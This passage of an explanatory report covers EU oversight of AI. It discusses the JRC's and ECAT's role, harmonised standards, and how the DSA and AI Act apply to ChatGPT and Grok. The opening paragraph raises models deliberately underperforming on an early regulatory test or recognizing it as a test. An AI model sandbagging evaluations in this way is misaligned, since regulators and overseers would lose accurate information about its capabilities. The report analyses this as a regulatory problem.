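The weak point of this approach is the cheap first test. If a model underperforms on it, either because its developer made it do so or because it recognizes the test, the regulator may never get to the more revealing tests. Mougan and colleagues would rely on a failure only if it is convincing and unambiguous, but they do not explain how to recognize a deliberate failure. They also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure how much a test reveals, so the final choice is still partly a value judgement.

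### Standards for high-risk systems

The JRC has also worked on the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Act requires these systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. A second request in 2025 updated the first to match the final text of the Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. JRC researchers give the committee technical input, but the national standards bodies vote on the drafts.

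The JRC also examined whether existing international standards would be enough. In a 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues pointed out that international standards on AI risk management mainly help an organization protect its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a bank could manage the financial risks of its credit-scoring software well and still treat some applicants unfairly.

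CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. The two organizations also shortened their procedures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In November 2025, the Commission cited the delay when it proposed the AI Omnibus. It would make the high-risk requirements apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

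These standards are of little use to providers of general-purpose models. Until there is a harmonised standard for models, the Act allows these providers to demonstrate compliance by following the code of practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote in a process run by the AI Office.

### How much of this was ECAT's work?

ECAT staff probably did some of this work, but the publications do not credit ECAT. David Fernández Llorca and Emilia Gómez edited the six studies, some of them with colleagues, and give the JRC in Seville as their affiliation. ECAT is based there too, but so are other JRC teams. Several of the editors also co-wrote an early ECAT report, but this overlap does not show that ECAT had a mandate to work on the AI Act.

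Outside experts wrote the six studies, so even the JRC's own part was mainly organizing and editing. The *Science* paper has 22 authors. Nine list the AI Office as an affiliation, and only two, Fernández Llorca and Gómez, are JRC researchers. The paper is about evaluating models, which the AI Office is supposed to work on with ECAT. The Joint Research Centre's official announcement, *New paper in Science* (2026), nevertheless describes the paper as the work of the AI Office and the JRC.

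## What happens when the DSA and the AI Act cover the same AI product?

When both laws cover an AI product, the company must comply with both and can face a separate case under each. The Commission enforces both laws for the largest services, but different teams in DG CONNECT run the cases, and the law limits what evidence they can share. ECAT already works for the DSA teams, so its tests of a chatbot could also help the AI Office.

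ChatGPT is the clearest example of a product covered by both laws. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' news report *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. That is about three and a half times the DSA's threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

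### Three sets of rules for ChatGPT

The AI Act has one set of rules for the model behind ChatGPT and another for the chatbot, which it treats as an AI system. The DSA applies to the search service. The last row of the table shows the maximum fines for a company with an assumed global annual turnover of €20 billion.

| | Model | Chatbot | Search service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | AI Act | DSA |
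| Main duties | Document the model, have a copyright policy, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Tell users they are talking to an AI, mark generated content, avoid prohibited practices | Assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo an annual audit, give researchers data, keep a public archive of ads |
| Supervisor | AI Office | AI Office | DG CONNECT's DSA teams, with Ireland's Media Commission for some duties |
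| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for a prohibited practice; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | 6% of turnover |
| At €20 billion | €600 million | €1.4 billion or €600 million | €1.2 billion |

Under the AI Act, the higher figure applies. For a large company with a turnover above €500 million, that is the percentage. If a chatbot's provider ignores an order, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For the company in the table, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

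The AI Act's rules for models have the widest effects because other companies build products on OpenAI's models. If the Commission made OpenAI restrict a model, those products would change too. A DSA case, by contrast, could lead OpenAI to change how ChatGPT selects and displays sources without altering the model.

### Does the designation cover conversations without a search?

The Commission announced ChatGPT's designation under the DSA without publishing the full decision, so at first nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI could be sure what the decision contained. In its statement, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and counted it as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a prompt.

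On a narrow reading, the DSA's strictest duties apply only when ChatGPT searches the web. They would cover a request to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico. The DSA's definition supports this reading because it describes a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", and a model that answers from its training alone does not search any.

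In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest that a broader reading is possible. As far as they can tell, the decision does not distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. Article 34 of the DSA also requires OpenAI to assess risks from the search engine's "related systems", and the chat function may be one of these. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service, which favours the narrow reading.

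The broader reading seems more practical, although that does not make it legally correct. The same model writes both kinds of answer in the same window, so it would be hard to assess the risks of one without assessing the other.

The Commission could have chosen a different label. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper from the think tank The Future Society, proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, partly because it hosts custom applications. But platforms are generally not liable for content their users upload. The Next Web argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have suggested that its answers are other people's content and helped OpenAI avoid liability for them.

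Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, fears that the search-engine designation doesn't cover the chatbot's own risks, such as emotional dependency and manipulative design. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, a cross-party group of lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. OpenAI's first risk assessment should show how the company interprets the designation.

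### What counts as a systemic risk?

The DSA has no general definition of systemic risk. Article 34 instead lists four groups of risks that the largest services must assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including media freedom and the rights of the child
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

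Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

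Both meanings cover manipulation. Suppose ChatGPT gives voters persuasive but false claims about a candidate. Under the DSA, the Commission would want to know how many users saw the claims, which sources ChatGPT used and whether OpenAI had done enough to reduce the risk. OpenAI could, for example, show official election information above the answer.

Under the AI Act's rules for AI models, the AI Office would ask whether the model can manipulate people on a large scale, in ChatGPT or any other product, and whether OpenAI properly tested for this. The fix might be to train the model further. Reach also matters under these rules, as the JRC's study on the subject argued.

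A third possibility is to use the AI Act's rules on systems, which prohibit AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies whether or not ChatGPT has searched the web, so it covers some of what Schaldemose fears the DSA will miss. But the Commission would have to show that significant harm had occurred or was likely, while the DSA requires a company to deal with risks before they become that serious.

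Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Politico that the AI Act's guidance was "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights". Although the Commission's list of risks for the most advanced models includes threats to fundamental rights, his concern has more force in the case of a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot. That is a typical DSA risk, but the DSA's strictest duties may not apply to the conversations in which it happens.

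### How the law tries to prevent double supervision

When a company builds AI into a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to that AI. According to Recital 118, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, the company is therefore presumed to have met the Act's corresponding duties unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

This would save OpenAI little work. The DSA has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to document how a company built its model, so the presumption cannot cover that duty. It also does not cover a risk such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, unless the DSA's reference to public security includes that risk. The presumption is most useful for risks like election manipulation, where a single assessment could serve both laws. Even then, a recital only guides how courts and regulators read the law and does not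 itself create an exemption.

Article 3(1)(e) of the Commission's 2024 decision on the AI Office requires coordinated enforcement. Like the decision's sentence on ECAT, this is an internal Commission instruction. It does not combine the cases or specify which team goes first.

The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), goes further. It rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to make the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems:

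- systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group
- systems that are themselves a very large online platform or search engine, or form part of one

ChatGPT belongs to both groups. OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot, so the AI Office would supervise the chatbot even if the DSA designation covered only search. The dispute over conversations therefore affects OpenAI's duties under the DSA much more than it affects who enforces the AI Act.

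The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI systems related to products such as medical devices and toys, systems for critical infrastructure such as power grids, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems from financial institutions, police and border authorities. The text does not repeat these exceptions for the second group. Read literally, it would put a medical AI tool under the AI Office if OpenAI built it into ChatGPT's search service, though the legislators may not have intended this.

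The AI Office's exclusive role covers the companies that provide these systems, but not their customers. If a recruitment agency uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants, national authorities supervise the agency. They also supervise a start-up that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model, unless the chatbot becomes part of a very large platform or search engine.

The preamble to the AI Omnibus suggests using the company's DSA risk assessment, safeguards and audit as the "first point of entry" for examining AI in the largest services. The DSA teams may then ask the AI Office for its opinion, including on whether the AI Act prohibits a practice. The AI Office can still open its own case.

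### Grok on X

The same overlap arises when a company builds an AI chatbot into a social network, as with Grok on X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children that then spread on X.

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before adding it (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The same day, the Commission extended an older investigation into X's recommender systems.

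X had published three annual risk reports, and none covered Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed its risks. If the Commission agrees that Grok is a related system, it will have a stronger argument for treating ChatGPT's conversations as a related system too.

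The outcome was still open in early December 2026. X's earlier €120 million fine, which was unrelated to Grok, concerned its blue checkmarks among other things and followed a two-year investigation, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. A Grok case of the same length would end in early 2028. X is challenging the fine in court with US government support, so it would probably fight a Grok decision as well.

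Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks this rule if it offers a system intended to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, such as refusing requests and filtering images. A user breaks the rule only by using a system in order to create such material.

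The ban shifts attention from X's risk management to Grok's safeguards. It also applies to companies of any size, including small "nudification" apps that are not subject to the DSA's strictest duties. But it cannot apply to what Grok did the previous winter, so the Commission has to rely on the DSA for that.

Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another ban more than it needed to enforce its existing rules. The criticism is fair for X, because the DSA already required X to deal with these risks, but it is weaker for the small apps.

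### Could ECAT's tests serve both cases?

ECAT could test ChatGPT for the DSA teams and, in principle, help the AI Office with the same work. For example, its researchers could pose as voters, ask thousands of questions about an election and record how often ChatGPT gave false or one-sided answers. The DSA teams could compare the results with OpenAI's risk assessment of its search service, and the AI Office could use them to decide whether the model behind ChatGPT needed closer testing.

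The main obstacle is that, according to the preamble to the AI Omnibus, the Commission may use information it obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a(8) makes part of this limit binding, since it allows the AI Office to use information it collects with its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. To avoid answering the same questions twice, a company might let the Commission reuse harmless documents, but it has little reason to agree to the reuse of damaging ones.

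It is less clear whether these limits apply to tests that anyone with an account could run. The results do not come from OpenAI's files, but ECAT would still have produced them for a DSA investigation. It would be safest for ECAT to share its method and the AI Office to repeat the test under its own powers. The method (the questions, fake user profiles and grading system) contains no information from OpenAI, so the limits should not apply to it.

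Confidential documents are harder to deal with. If ECAT's experts had read OpenAI's internal risk reports for a DSA case, they could not forget them when advising the AI Office, and they might know exactly which document to request. The Commission could assign different experts to each case, though that would be difficult for a unit of ECAT's size. The AI Office could also request the documents itself, but it would have to state the legal basis and purpose.

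The preamble allows the DSA teams to ask the AI Office about the outcome of an AI Act risk assessment, but it requires the company's consent before they use information obtained under the AI Act. It does not explain how the Office could give a useful opinion without passing on some of that information.

Shared tests could also increase the risk of punishing a company twice for the same conduct. If Grok produces illegal images again in 2027, the Commission could fine X up to 6% of turnover under the DSA for poor risk management, and the AI Office could fine Grok's provider up to 7% for offering a prohibited system. If one company with a turnover of €20 billion had to pay both fines, the total could reach €2.6 billion.

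EU law restricts double punishment through the principle of *ne bis in idem*. According to the preamble to the AI Omnibus, authorities should respect this principle and take account of any final fine for the same conduct, so that the total is proportionate. The Commission could argue that failing to assess a risk and offering an unsafe product are different offences. That argument would probably be harder to make if both cases relied on the same ECAT test.

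### Is a single supervisor better?

EU legislators argue that giving these powers to the Commission makes enforcement more coherent, because it already supervises AI models and the largest online services. Without the amendment, a national authority might investigate ChatGPT as an AI system while the Commission investigated its model and search engine. OpenAI could then receive conflicting orders.

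But the amendment does not merge the AI Office with the DSA teams, so a product can still face two investigations and two fines. The legislators evidently saw this risk, because they added the instructions on coordination and total fines. Schaldemose's concern about gaps also remains, since a single supervisor cannot apply DSA duties to conversations that the DSA does not cover.

Leufer is more hopeful about the designation, which he sees as a chance for the Commission to examine ChatGPT's design, as it has done with addictive features on Meta's services. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that from January 2027, outside researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. Their findings could reveal problems that neither Commission team was looking for.

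The new arrangement also makes national authorities more dependent on the AI Office. An authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the AI Act can no longer take enforcement action against OpenAI, but it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and it can refuse if it gives reasons.
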